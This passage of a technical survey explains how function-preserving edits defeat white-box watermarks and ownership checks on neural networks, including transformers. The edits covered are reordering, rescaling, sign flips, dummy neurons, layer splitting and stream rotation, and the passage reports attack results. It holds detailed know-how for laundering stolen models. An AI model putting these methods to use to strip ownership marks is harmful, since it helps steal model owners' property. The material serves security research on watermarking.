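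The attacker can adjust every weight in the model but not the passport, which the owner holds. For example, suppose a filter has weights 2 and 1 for two input channels, and the passport has values 3 and −4 for the same channels. The scale γ is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−4) = 2. If the attacker swaps the two neurons that produce these channels, the filter's weights become 1 and 2. Ordinary images still pass through correctly because their activations are swapped too, but the passport values stay in their original order, so γ becomes 1 × 3 + 2 × (−4) = −5.

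Rescaling causes the same mismatch. If the attacker multiplies the first of the two neurons by 4, the filter's first weight drops from 2 to 0.5 to compensate. Real activations from that neuron are four times larger, so their contribution to the filter's output is unchanged. But the passport value is still 3, so γ becomes 0.5 × 3 + 1 × (−4) = −2.5.

When the attacker negates a filter, the scale γ and shift β computed from the two passports also change sign. The sign changes in the filter and γ cancel in the scaled part of the output, but nothing cancels the change in β. If the scaled part is 1 and β was 0.5, the channel's output falls from 1.5 to 0.5. The attacker's version of the model instead stores β as an ordinary number, which the attacker leaves unchanged.

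| Edit to the DeepIPR model | Accuracy with the owner's passport |
|---|---|
| None | 67.89% |
| Reordering | 1.77% |
| Rescaling | 1.13% |
| Sign flips | 4.91% |
| All three | 0.30% |

DeepIPR uses group normalization, which calculates the mean and standard deviation for each input over a group of channels. The attacker can't edit these statistics, but they change automatically when the weights change. Yan and colleagues therefore reorder neurons within groups, move whole groups, and give all neurons in a group the same scaling factor. Sign flips must also cover the whole group, because otherwise the group's mean would not simply change sign.

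The accuracy requirement can fail with far fewer edited neurons than it takes to break the signature. In the model with passport-aware normalization, editing one neuron in sixteen produced a BER of only 8.04%, but accuracy with the owner's passport dropped from 72.73% to 1%, as bad as with a forged passport. The BER rose to 30.28% with a quarter of the neurons edited and 45.83% with half.

The attacker can also choose the signs instead of drawing them at random. Yan and colleagues describe how an attacker could flip the signs of the stored scales in a DeepIPR model so that they encode the attacker's own signature, again without changing the output. This requires no training, unlike earlier ways of overwriting a watermark.

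### An independent test on larger networks

Li and colleagues tested reordering and positive rescaling, without sign flips, on six networks: an autoencoder (which compresses and reconstructs images), the small digit classifier LeNet, ResNet-34, a Transformer language model, and two large pretrained models. The large models were ResNet-101, which classifies photos, and RoBERTa-Large, a language model of about 1.1 gigabytes that they adapted to classify sentences as positive or negative.

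Their five verifiers were the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, DeepSigns, MTLSign, and two tests from DeepJudge, a framework for testing whether one model is a copy of another. MTLSign trains a small classifier to read labels for 400 secret inputs from the model's activations. DeepJudge-1 measures the distance between the two models' activations on 100 chosen inputs, and DeepJudge-2 compares which neurons are active.

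For each type of network, Li and colleagues trained 20 marked models and 20 independent ones. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a verifier scores a randomly chosen marked model as more like the owner's than a randomly chosen independent one. An AUC of 1.0 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Each verifier used two layers, and all had an AUC of 1.0 before the attack.

| Verifier | AUC, one marked layer edited | AUC, both edited |
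|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | 0.54–0.77 | 0.48–0.54 |
| MTLSign | 0.54–0.77 | 0.41–0.55 |
| DeepSigns | 0.55–0.85 | 0.40–0.54 |
| DeepJudge-1 | 0–0.22 | 0–0.05 |
| DeepJudge-2 | 0.54–0.80 | 0.50–0.59 |

The ranges cover all six networks. Editing one layer leaves half the evidence intact, so some verifiers could still partly separate copies from independent models. With both layers edited, the highest AUC was 0.59, for DeepJudge-2 on LeNet. An attacker who doesn't know which layers the owner marked can edit all of them. The two pretrained models were no harder to attack than the small ones.

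A scheme that counts wrong bits gives an edited copy an error of about 50%, the same as an independent model, so the AUC is near 0.5. DeepJudge-1's AUC can fall lower because it measures a distance between activations, which has no upper limit. If a neuron's activation is 2 in the owner's model and 5 in an independent one, the distance is 3. Multiplying the copy's neuron by 10 gives an activation of 20 and a distance of 18, so the copy looks less like the owner's model than the independent one does. When this happens for every pair of models, the AUC is 0, as it was for five networks. ResNet-34 had an AUC of 0.05.

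An AUC of 0 means the score separates the groups perfectly but ranks them in reverse, so a verifier could flag models with unusually large distances. Li and colleagues note that this would reveal the editing but not prove who owns the model, since anyone can rescale the neurons of any network.

### Cost compared with pruning

Li and colleagues compared their attack with two older removal methods. Neuron pruning set randomly chosen weights to zero. Fine-pruning pruned the model and then trained it for 20 epochs on the original data to recover the lost accuracy. They continued each attack until every verifier's AUC was below 0.6. The table gives the time in seconds and, for the two pruning methods, the accuracy lost in percentage points.

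| Network | Reordering and rescaling | Neuron pruning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 3.3 s | 48.4 s, 54.1 points | 68.9 s, 1.7 points |
| ResNet-34 | 11.0 s | 17.2 s, 55.4 points | 418.5 s, 3.6 points |
| ResNet-101 | 42.6 s | 193.1 s, 39.3 points | 2,859.2 s, 3.3 points |
| RoBERTa-Large | 103.4 s | 362.7 s, 11.2 points | 1,685.4 s, 2.9 points |

Reordering and rescaling did not reduce accuracy in any of the networks. Neuron pruning ruined most of the classifiers before it defeated all the verifiers. Fine-pruning did less harm, but took 67 times as long as reordering and rescaling on ResNet-101 and required the original training data. An attacker with that data could accept fine-pruning's three-point loss of accuracy, so reordering and rescaling are most useful to attackers without it.

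Reordering and rescaling can also be combined with fine-tuning or fine-pruning. In a separate test, fine-tuning alone left every AUC at 0.98 or higher, and fine-pruning left every AUC at 0.93 or higher. When Li and colleagues added reordering and rescaling, no AUC was above 0.57. They recommend that an attacker fine-tune or fine-prune first, because rescaling changes the weights so much that the usual training settings no longer suit the model.

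### Whether newer schemes test for these edits

Several years after these results, *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (2026), a study of how to recover attacked models, still describes most white-box extractors as tied to neuron positions. Its main attack includes reordering and rescaling, but designers of new watermarks don't always test against these changes.

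*Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (Sangeeth, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme that adds a secret sequence of numbers to one layer's weights. Each number is computed from the previous one by the rule *x*ₙ₊₁ = *r* *x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ), where a tiny change in *r* or in the starting value soon produces a completely different sequence. The owner multiplies the sequence by a small constant, such as 0.01, and adds one term to each weight in order. To check a suspect model, the verifier subtracts stored weights from the suspect's weights, position by position, and searches for the secret values that best reproduce the difference.

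They report only one removal attack, fine-tuning, on two small image classifiers. For the one trained on handwritten digits, the search returned *r* = 3.911 after the attack, close to the true value of 3.9, compared with 3.646 for a model marked with other secret values. They acknowledge that they have not tested pruning or overwriting, and they report no test of reordering or rescaling. The method seems unlikely to pass such a test, because after reordering the subtraction would compare unrelated weights, and after rescaling the difference would consist mostly of the change in scale.

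Other designers have tested reordering. In *MeMark*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) watermark spiking neural networks, whose neurons accumulate input over time and fire when their internal state crosses a threshold. Each bit depends on whether a secretly chosen neuron is above or below its threshold at a chosen moment. They embedded 20 separate 64-bit messages in copies of SpikeGPT, a language model with 215 million parameters, and required at least 51 of the 64 bits to match.

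All 20 messages passed after fine-tuning, after compression to 8-bit numbers, and after removal of 90% of the weights, although the removal ruined the language model. None passed after the neurons were reordered, and the average number of matching bits fell from 59.4 to 32.6, about half of the 64. All 20 passed again after Riaño and colleagues matched the neurons to those of the original model.

Rescaling did not defeat this scheme. In a spiking network, multiplying a neuron's input without adjusting its threshold changes when the neuron fires, and therefore the output. If the attacker scales the threshold too, the output stays the same, and so does every extracted bit, because the extractor compares the neuron's state with that same threshold.

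*Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) reports a scheme that withstood reordering without any such matching. The scheme stores the message in certain frequency components of convolutional filters, and the paper gives a theoretical guarantee that these components resist reordering and rescaling. After random reordering of the marked layer's filters, the detection rate was 100% for the image classifier AlexNet on each of four datasets. An attacker can also reorder the preceding layer, which leaves the filters in place but rearranges the input channels inside each one.

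## Adding dummy neurons and changing layer shapes

Reordering, rescaling and sign flips leave every layer the same size. An attacker can also add neurons, which makes the layers wider and gives the extractor more numbers than its secret matrix can take. Yan and colleagues presented this attack at the USENIX Security conference in 2023 and called it neural structural obfuscation. The added neurons, called dummy neurons, leave the model's output unchanged for every input, either alone or as a group. Like reordering, the attack requires no data, no training and no knowledge of the watermark.

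### Three ways to build dummy neurons

The simplest dummy neuron, which Yan and colleagues call NeuronZero, has either all-zero outgoing weights or all-zero incoming weights and bias. The attacker can choose the other set freely. The neuron adds nothing to the next layer, because either the next layer multiplies its activation by zero or the activation itself is ReLU(0) = 0.

A clique (NeuronClique) is a group of two or more neurons with identical incoming weights and with outgoing weights that sum to zero. All members therefore have the same activation *a*. If their outgoing weights to some neuron in the next layer are *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ, together they contribute *v*₁*a* + … + *v*ₙ*a* = (*v*₁ + … + *v*ₙ)*a* = 0. The attacker can draw these weights at random from the same range as the model's own weights, except for the last member's outgoing weights, which must cancel the others.

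NeuronSplit replaces a neuron with several copies that have the same incoming weights and bias, and therefore the same activation *a*. The copies' outgoing weights sum to the original outgoing weight *v*, so together they contribute (*v*₁ + … + *v*ₙ)*a* = *va*, as the original neuron did.

Cliques and splits work with any activation function because their proofs require only that all members of a group have the same activation. If normalization follows the layer, the attacker gives every member of a group the same normalization parameters. In a convolutional layer, each outgoing weight is a small grid of numbers, and the condition on the sum of the weights must hold at every position in the grid.

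### Splitting a neuron in the example

In the three-neuron network, neuron A has incoming weights (3, 1) and an outgoing weight of 1. Suppose the attacker replaces it with two copies, A₁ and A₂, with outgoing weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The table shows the result for the input (1, 1).

| Neuron | Incoming weights | Average | Activation | Outgoing weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | (3, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
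| A₂ | (3, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| B | (−2, 0) | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Although the contributions still add up to 3, the extractor now has four averages, (2, 2, −1, 0.5), but each row of the secret matrix *X* has only three entries. The multiplication is undefined, so the extractor returns no bits.

### Why insertion runs from the last layer to the first

A verifier can easily recognize a neuron whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero and delete it without affecting the model. Cliques and splits have ordinary-looking weights, but a verifier could detect them because their incoming weights are identical. Yan and colleagues hide these duplicates by working from the last hidden layer to the first.

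Suppose a clique in the second hidden layer has two members, and each has an incoming weight of 3 from the same first-layer neuron. The attacker splits that neuron into two copies. Each clique member then needs two weights that sum to 3, and the attacker can choose a different pair for each, such as 1 and 2 for one member and 5 and −2 for the other. The copies have the same activation, so both clique members still receive three times that activation. They still respond identically to every input, even though their incoming weights now differ.

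If the attacker worked from front to back, the split would come first, and the clique would then get identical weights from both copies. No later step would change those weights. Even in the recommended order, duplicates remain visible in the first hidden layer because no hidden layer comes before it. A verifier who wants to remove dummy neurons can start there.

### Camouflage through rescaling, reordering and kernel padding

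Rescaling hides the remaining duplicates from a simple search for equal weights. In the example, the attacker can triple A₂'s incoming weights to (9, 3) and reduce its outgoing weight from 0.6 to 0.2. A₂'s activation rises to 12, but its contribution stays at 2.4. The two copies' incoming weights are now proportional instead of equal. Reordering then scatters the dummy neurons among the original ones, so a verifier can't find them by looking at the end of each layer.

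Kernel padding changes the shape of the filters in a convolutional layer. In its simplest form, the attacker surrounds each 3 × 3 grid of weights with a ring of zeros, making it 5 × 5, and adds one more pixel of padding around the layer's input so that the output keeps its size. The output values don't change either, because the added weights are all zero. In the main experiment of Uchida and colleagues, this would increase the extractor's input from 576 numbers to 5 × 5 × 64 = 1,600.

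A ring of zeros is easy to spot, so Yan and colleagues also describe a version with other numbers in the ring. The attacker first splits every neuron in the preceding layer into two copies. In each filter of the next layer, the grids for the two copies get opposite numbers in their rings, such as 0.3 and −0.3. The copies produce identical activation maps, so the rings' contributions cancel. The padded layer has twice as many input channels and 25 weights per grid instead of 9, so it needs about 5.6 times as many weights even with the same number of filters.

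### Size errors and noisy extraction

Dummy neurons can stop an extractor from running, or make it return noise after the verifier corrects the size. Yan and colleagues found that eight of the nine schemes they tested could not run on the edited models. For the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, adding 13 neurons to the 64 in the layer before the marked one gives 3 × 3 × 77 = 693 averages, but the secret matrix has only 576 columns. DeepSigns fails in the same way because its list of average activations becomes longer. IPR-GAN finds more signs than the message has bits, and the QR code of Lottery Verification has the wrong dimensions.

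Greedy Residuals is the exception. It still runs because it selects a fixed number of large values, but the dummy neurons' weights change which values it selects.

A size error stops the published procedure, but it doesn't show that the suspect model is independent. Someone may have widened the layers of a stolen copy, or the model's owner may have trained a different architecture. To find out, a verifier must choose which neurons to leave out before running the extractor.

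Yan and colleagues tested a repair rule they call Max-First. In each layer, it drops the neurons with the smallest average incoming and outgoing weights until the expected number remains. The idea comes from Greedy Residuals.

In the split example, the average absolute value of each neuron's three weights is about 1.47 for A₁, 1.53 for A₂, 1.33 for B and 0.67 for C. Max-First therefore drops C, an original neuron, and keeps both copies of A. The extractor gets (2, 2, −1), computes sums of 1, 1 and 7, and reads 111 instead of 100. Dropping either copy of A would have restored the message.

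### Results on nine schemes

The attack left the performance scores of all nine watermarked models unchanged. To compare schemes with different thresholds, Yan and colleagues multiplied each bit error rate (BER) by 50% and divided it by the scheme's threshold. If the resulting adjusted BER is above 50%, the verifier would no longer recognize the copy.

With the Max-First repair, the attacker needed to add fewer than 5% dummy neurons to push the adjusted BER above 50% for most schemes. The table lists the individual results that Yan and colleagues quote, nearly all measured after this repair.

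| Scheme | Construction | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | Clique, split | BER above 50% with fewer than 5% added neurons |
| RIGA | Split | BER of 76.04% |
| Greedy Residuals | Clique | BER of 57.57% |
| IPR-GAN | Not specified | At most 55.86% of bits match |
| DeepSigns | Split | BER of 47.59% |
| IPR-IC | Clique | BER of 56.95% |
| IPR-IC | Split | BER of 52.60% |
| DeepIPR | Not specified | BER of 51.25% with 50% added neurons |
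| Passport-aware normalization | Split | BER of 56.17% |

The DeepSigns result is weaker than it looks. The message "this is my signature" has 20 characters, or 160 bits, and no whole number of wrong bits out of 160 gives 47.59%. But 65 wrong bits give a BER of 40.63%, which becomes 47.59% after the adjustment, so the quoted figure seems to be an adjusted one. If so, the actual error was below DeepSigns' threshold of 42.68%, and a verifier using Max-First would still have recognized this copy. The RIGA figure is also consistent with an adjusted value, based on 104 wrong bits out of 160, but even the unadjusted error of 65% is well above RIGA's threshold.

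Yan and colleagues also identify Lottery Verification as an exception. Adding 1% dummy neurons changes the size of its QR code and makes the code undecodable, but they report that the scheme remains robust once a repair restores the size. They conclude that it would withstand dummy neurons better than the other schemes if its designers handled size changes properly. The evidence is mixed, since the same paper describes the repaired code as heavily distorted.

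*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* repeats the attack on all nine schemes with four image networks trained on handwritten digits. With 20% added neurons, between 37.5% and 63.3% of the message bits matched, which is close to chance, and accuracy did not change. For Lottery Verification, between 39% and 55% matched. But these attacks also reordered and rescaled some neurons, and reordering alone breaks Lottery Verification. The results therefore confirm that the combined attack works, but they don't show how well Lottery Verification resists dummy neurons alone.

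### A preliminary test on DeepJudge

Yan and colleagues also tried dummy neurons against DeepJudge, the copy-testing framework that Li and colleagues attacked with reordering and rescaling. DeepJudge calculates several distances between the suspect model and the owner's model, compares them with thresholds, and combines the results by voting (*Copy, Right?*, 2021). To hide a copy, an attacker has to push the distances above the thresholds.

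Four of DeepJudge's six measures use activations inside the network, and the verifier could not calculate them for the edited models without a size repair. The table gives the distances after the repair. An exact copy has a distance of 0 on every measure.

| Measure | Threshold | Zero neurons | Cliques | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron output distance | 1.79 | 3.82 | 259.20 | 0.03 |
| Neuron activation distance | 6.14 | 113.78 | 8.1 | 1.31 |
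| Layer output distance | 6.89 | 8.16 | 1,309.98 | 1.61 |
| Layer activation distance | 3.01 | 3.17 | 7.97 | 0.88 |

Zero neurons and cliques exceeded all four thresholds, while splits exceeded none. Yan and colleagues conclude that DeepJudge fails to identify the stolen model, but after the repair their figures support this only for zero neurons and cliques. Splits probably did worse because each copy keeps the activation of the neuron it replaces, so if the repair drops the extra copies, the remaining activations are nearly those of the owner's model.

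### What the attack costs

Generating dummy neurons takes only random sampling and a little arithmetic, but the model stays larger afterward. If two successive layers each gain a fraction ρ more neurons, the number of weights between them grows by a factor of (1 + ρ)².

| Added neurons per layer | Weights between two widened layers |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.10 times as many |
| 20% | 1.44 times as many |
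| 50% | 2.25 times as many |

The number of multiplications grows by the same factor, so the model also runs more slowly. Repeated insertion compounds the growth. After three rounds of adding 20% more neurons, a layer is 1.73 times as wide, and the number of weights between two such layers has roughly tripled. The slowdown is small if an attacker needs to add only 5%, but larger if the attacker adds many neurons or uses the form of kernel padding that requires more computation.

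The change is also visible to anyone who inspects the architecture. The first layer of a standard ResNet-18 has 64 channels, and adding 5% brings the count to 68, whereas reordering neurons doesn't change layer sizes. Someone who only queries the model sees no difference except possibly in speed, because the inputs and outputs keep their format. In networks with branches, the attacker must also coordinate the insertions wherever the branches meet.

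### DeepEclipse splits layers instead of neurons

*DeepEclipse* (Pegoraro, Segna and colleagues, 2024) changes the shapes of layers without adding dummy neurons. Its base attack is designed for passive verifiers, which follow the published procedure and stop if that fails. Its advanced attack is designed for active verifiers, which inspect the whole model and try to undo the changes.

For a fully connected layer that computes *Wx* + *b*, the base attack works as follows.

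1. Choose a random matrix *G* with more rows than the layer has neurons, and with columns that are linearly independent.
2. Calculate *G*⁺ = (*G*ᵀ*G*)⁻¹*G*ᵀ. This matrix undoes *G*, because *G*⁺*G* = (*G*ᵀ*G*)⁻¹*G*ᵀ*G* = *I*, the identity matrix.
3. Replace the layer with two layers in sequence. The first has the weights *GW*, and the second has the weights *G*⁺ and the bias *b*.

The new pair computes *G*⁺*GWx* + *b* = *Wx* + *b*, so the output stays the same. For instance, if a layer has one neuron with a weighted sum of 3, the attacker could choose *G* with entries 1 and 2, which gives *G*⁺ entries of 0.2 and 0.4. The first new layer outputs 3 and 6, and the second outputs 0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.

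In a layer with several neurons, each row of *GW* is a mixture of all the original neurons' weights, which reordering and rescaling cannot produce. A ReLU between *G* and *G*⁺ would normally prevent this mixing, so the attacker leaves it out. If the preceding layer ends in ReLU and *GW* contains only positive numbers, the attacker can insert a ReLU as a disguise, because its inputs would never be negative.

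For convolutional layers, the base attack pads the kernels with zeros. An active verifier could undo both edits by multiplying *G*⁺ and *GW* together and cutting off the ring of zeros.

The advanced attack makes this harder but no longer preserves the model's function exactly. In fully connected layers, it merges *G*⁺ into the next original layer and skips the activation function between them. In convolutional layers, it puts small random numbers in the ring, multiplies the layer's weights by a random factor, and divides the next layer's weights by the same factor. To limit the loss of accuracy, Pegoraro and colleagues first look for layers that probably contain a watermark. They treat each layer's weights as a signal and calculate its frequency components, which fluctuated less in watermarked layers than in unmarked ones.

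The experiments covered eight schemes that mark fully connected layers, tested on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, and ten that mark convolutional layers, tested on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. Some schemes appear in both groups. Before the attack, the confidence that the extracted signature matched the owner's ranged from 89.7% to 100%.

| Result | Fully connected layers | Convolutional layers |
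|---|---|---|
| Base attack: extraction impossible | 5 of 8 schemes | 6 of 10 schemes |
| Base attack: confidence for the others | 19.1–51.2% | 36.6–49.6% |
| Base attack: accuracy lost | None | None |
| Advanced attack: extraction impossible | None | 2 of 10 schemes |
| Advanced attack: confidence for the others | 23.5–48.1% | 24.9–47.9% |
| Advanced attack: accuracy lost | 0.2–2.7 points | 0.2–3.7 points |

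After the base attack, ResNet-18 took 1.31 seconds to process the test images, up from 1.24. The small network slowed down more, from 0.56 to 0.68 seconds. After the advanced attack, both networks ran slightly faster than the watermarked originals.

Pegoraro and colleagues argue that dummy neurons would not fool an active verifier, who could find them by comparing the edited model with the original. Such a comparison could also expose their own attack. A verifier who has the original matrix *W* can try to solve for a matrix *G* that turns *W* into the suspect's weights. If the layer has more inputs than neurons, an exact solution would almost never exist for an unrelated layer, so finding one would be strong evidence of copying.

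Pegoraro and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier could attempt this and suggest hiding *G* behind further layers. But in their experiments, the active verifier only reshaped the edited weights or activations to the expected size and ran the usual extractor. We therefore can't tell from the low confidence scores whether the attack would withstand a direct comparison with the owner's model.

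## Function-preserving changes in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, contain many pairs of matrices with no activation function between them. An attacker can therefore mix their neurons without the layer splitting that DeepEclipse uses.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its embedding matrix *E* has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. In Meta's LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, each row has 4,096 numbers. The rows for the input tokens enter the residual stream, which carries one list of numbers per token through the network. Each block computes an update from the stream and adds it back. At the end, an output matrix *H* converts the stream into a score for every candidate next token.

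Attention blocks pass information between tokens. Each block has several parallel heads, each with four matrices, *Q*, *K*, *V* and *O*. From a token's list *x*, the head calculates a query *xQ*, a key *xK* and a value *xV*. It scores how much token *x* should draw on token *y* by multiplying the query of *x* by the key of *y* entry by entry and adding the products, which gives *xQK*ᵀ*y*ᵀ. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by *O*, and adds the result to the stream.

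Feed-forward blocks process each token separately through one hidden layer, with incoming weights *W*₁ and outgoing weights *W*₂. A normalization step comes before each block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's vector, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned scale *g* and adds a learned shift. LLaMA uses RMSNorm, a simpler version that only divides by the root mean square and multiplies by *g*.

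Transformer papers usually represent activations as row vectors and compute *xW* instead of *Wx*. A neuron's incoming weights then form a column of one matrix, and its outgoing weights form a row of the next.

### The main changes

*Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes many of the changes in the table, and later papers add the others. *P* is a permutation matrix, *R* is a rotation, and *A* and *B* are invertible matrices.

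| Change | Edit to the weights | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the stream | *EP*; *P*ᵀ*W* for matrices that take the stream as input; *WP* for matrices that add to it | One order for the whole model |
| Reorder heads | Exchange the heads' matrices | Separate order for each block |
| Reorder feed-forward neurons | *W*₁*P* and *P*ᵀ*W*₂ | Separate order for each block |
| Mix queries and keys | *QA* and *K*(*A*⁻¹)ᵀ | Rotary position encoding restricts *A* |
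| Mix values | *VB* and *B*⁻¹*O* | Any invertible *B* |
| Move scale out of normalization | Multiply *g* and the shift by α; divide the matching rows of the next matrices by α | Any non-zero α for each entry |
| Rescale a gated neuron | Multiply its "up" weights by *c*; divide its outgoing weights by *c* | Gated blocks, any non-zero *c* |
| Rotate the stream | As for reordering, with *R* instead of *P* | RMSNorm, with its scales moved out first |

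Every block must use the same order for the entries of the residual stream because each block adds its output to the stream entry by entry, as in a residual image network. The attacker must also reorder the normalization parameters and any biases that enter the stream. Attention heads are easier to reorder because the block sums their results, and order doesn't affect a sum.

### Mixing inside attention heads

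The matrices *Q* and *K* affect the scores only through their product. If the attacker replaces *Q* with *QA* and *K* with *K*(*A*⁻¹)ᵀ, the score becomes *xQAA*⁻¹*K*ᵀ*y*ᵀ, and *AA*⁻¹ cancels. For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (4, 1) have the score 1 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 6. If *A* has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the query becomes (1, 3), the key becomes (3, 1), and the score is still 1 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 6. The second entry of the new query is the sum of both old entries, so the edit has mixed two neurons.

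The same kind of change works between *V* and *O*. A head only takes a weighted average of the values, so multiplying every value by *B* multiplies their average by *B*, which *B*⁻¹ in *O* then cancels. In some models, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses these changes to compress models, notes that all heads in such a group must share the same change to their values.

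Attention without rotary position encoding allows almost no other function-preserving changes. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier theorem that if two attention blocks give the same output for every input, they differ only in the order of their heads and in invertible matrices of these two kinds. The theorem assumes that all the matrices have full rank and that no two heads in a block have the same product *QK*ᵀ, which holds for almost all weights.

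### What rotary position encoding rules out

Attention alone ignores the order of tokens, so a model has to encode their positions. The original transformer added a pattern of sines and cosines to the embeddings, which does not affect the set of allowed changes. LLaMA and many later models instead use rotary encoding, which groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score for two tokens at distance *n* becomes *xQT*ₙ*K*ᵀ*y*ᵀ, where *T*ₙ contains the rotations for that distance.

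The matrix *T*ₙ now stands between *Q* and *K*. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives which changes remain:

1. Suppose the attacker replaces *Q* with *QA* and *K* with *KC*. The scores stay the same only if *AT*ₙ*C*ᵀ = *T*ₙ for every distance *n*.
2. At distance 0 there is no rotation, so *AC*ᵀ must be the identity matrix, and *C*ᵀ = *A*⁻¹.
3. Substituting this into the first condition gives *AT*ₙ = *T*ₙ*A*. The matrix *A* must therefore commute with all the rotations.
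4. The pairs rotate at different speeds, so *A* can't mix entries from different pairs. Within a pair, only a rotation combined with a scaling commutes with other rotations.

The matrix from the example fails this condition. If the encoding rotates the key by 90 degrees, the original key (4, 1) becomes (−1, 4) and its score is 7. The edited key (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3) and its score is 8.

In a head with 128 entries per query, the attacker can choose only 128 numbers for *A* instead of 128² = 16,384. Tran and colleagues prove that, for almost all weights, no other changes between queries and keys preserve the output. Even exchanging two entries changes it. The values are not rotated, so the attacker can still choose any invertible *B*. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the attacker can also still reorder the stream, because the encoding acts inside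 the heads.

### Normalization scales and gated blocks

No activation function separates a normalization step from the matrices that follow it. An attacker can therefore change an entry of *g* from 2 to −1 and multiply the matching weights in those matrices by −2. A weight of 3, for example, becomes −6, and its product with the entry of *g* is still 6. In a ReLU layer, the scaling factor would have to be positive. The attacker must correct every matrix that uses the normalized stream, including *Q*, *K* and *V* in all heads of an attention block.

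Feed-forward blocks with GELU allow reordering but no exact rescaling. Many recent models use gated blocks, which have incoming weights *G* ("gate") and *U* ("up") and outgoing weights *D*. The block computes (*s*(*xG*) ⊙ *xU*)*D*, where *s* is the activation function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Only the gate passes through *s*, so the attacker can multiply a neuron's up weights by any nonzero number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the output. If a neuron's gate gives 0.5 after activation, its up value is 4 and its outgoing weight is 3, it contributes 0.5 × 4 × 3 = 6. With a factor of −2, it contributes 0.5 × (−8) × (−1.5), which is also 6.

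An attacker can't mix feed-forward neurons in the same way. A rotation placed just before *D* cancels with its inverse inside *D*, but *GaugeQuant* notes that the rotation can't be fully merged into the model's weights. To merge fully, it would have to pass back through the entry-by-entry product and the activation function. Feed-forward neurons therefore stay unmixed, even when the attacker mixes the attention heads and the stream.

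### Rotating the whole residual stream

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves that one can rotate the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm without changing the model's output, a property called "computational invariance". A rotation *R* satisfies *RR*ᵀ = *I* and preserves a vector's length. Without its learned scale, RMSNorm only divides a vector by a multiple of its length, so RMSNorm(*xR*) = RMSNorm(*x*)*R*.

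Replacing *E* with *ER* rotates the stream at the start. In each block, the edited input matrix *R*ᵀ*W* undoes the rotation, so the queries, keys, values and feed-forward activations are the same as before. The edited output matrix *WR* then rotates the block's update to match the stream. At the end, *R*ᵀ*H* removes the rotation, so the scores for the next token are unchanged.

The learned scales would interfere with a rotation because they scale each entry differently, so the attacker first multiplies them into the next matrices, leaving every scale at 1. LayerNorm is also a problem because it subtracts the mean. Rotating (3, 4) by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3), but LayerNorm turns both into (−1, 1). Ashkboos and colleagues therefore move the subtraction into the embedding and the preceding output matrices, and replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm. The output stays the same, though the switch is visible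 in the architecture.

A customer with a valid license could apply such a rotation for ordinary reasons, so it isn't evidence of bad intent. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the stream so that its least important directions line up with individual entries, which they then delete. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 while keeping 99% of its performance on standard tasks. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to prepare models for storage with 4-bit numbers.

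Rotation is harder for a verifier to undo than reordering. Suppose the embeddings of two tokens are (5, 0) and (0, 5), and a rotation turns them into (3, 4) and (−4, 3). The first column of *E* has changed from (5, 0) to (3, −4), which is not a multiple of either original column, so a verifier can't recover the originals by only reordering and rescaling columns. A verifier who has the original *E* can find the rotation *R* by solving *E*′ = *ER*, where *E*′ is the suspect's embedding matrix. The same kind of comparison could expose DeepEclipse.

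### Using the changes to carry a message

Fernandez and colleagues use these edits to mark models. The provider gives each customer a copy with a different set of edits, which encodes the customer's identity, to trace leaks, as Uchida and colleagues suggested for their watermark. Marking requires no training, but the provider must keep the original model to read the mark.

1. For each place in the network, the provider draws 256 random edits of one kind, such as 256 orders of the feed-forward neurons.
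2. The customer's identity is a sequence of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. Each byte selects one of the 256 edits at one place.
3. To read a byte from a leaked copy, the provider applies all 256 edits to the original weights and picks the result closest to the leaked weights.
4. The provider compares the bytes with every customer's identity and accepts a match if the number of wrong bytes is below a threshold.

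The tests used LLaMA, whose 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers. The orders of heads and feed-forward neurons together carried two bytes per layer, or 64 bytes across the model. Normalization scales carried another 64 bytes, and rotations between queries and keys carried 32, for a total of 160 bytes, or 1,280 bits. A single order of 4,096 neurons could in theory encode about 43,000 bits, but the extractor has to try every candidate.

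The table gives the share of bytes that the provider recovered after various modifications. To save time, the extractor used only 100 rows of each matrix. The figures in brackets are for extraction from full matrices, which took around 20 minutes.

| Mark carried by | Random noise | 3-bit storage | Half the weights removed | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 51.4% (99.6%) | 72.0% (100%) | 100% | 100% |
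| Query-key rotations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Normalization scales | 100% | 98.1% (100%) | 100% | 100% |
| All three | 60.8% (99.8%) | 70.0% (99.4%) | 100% | 100% |

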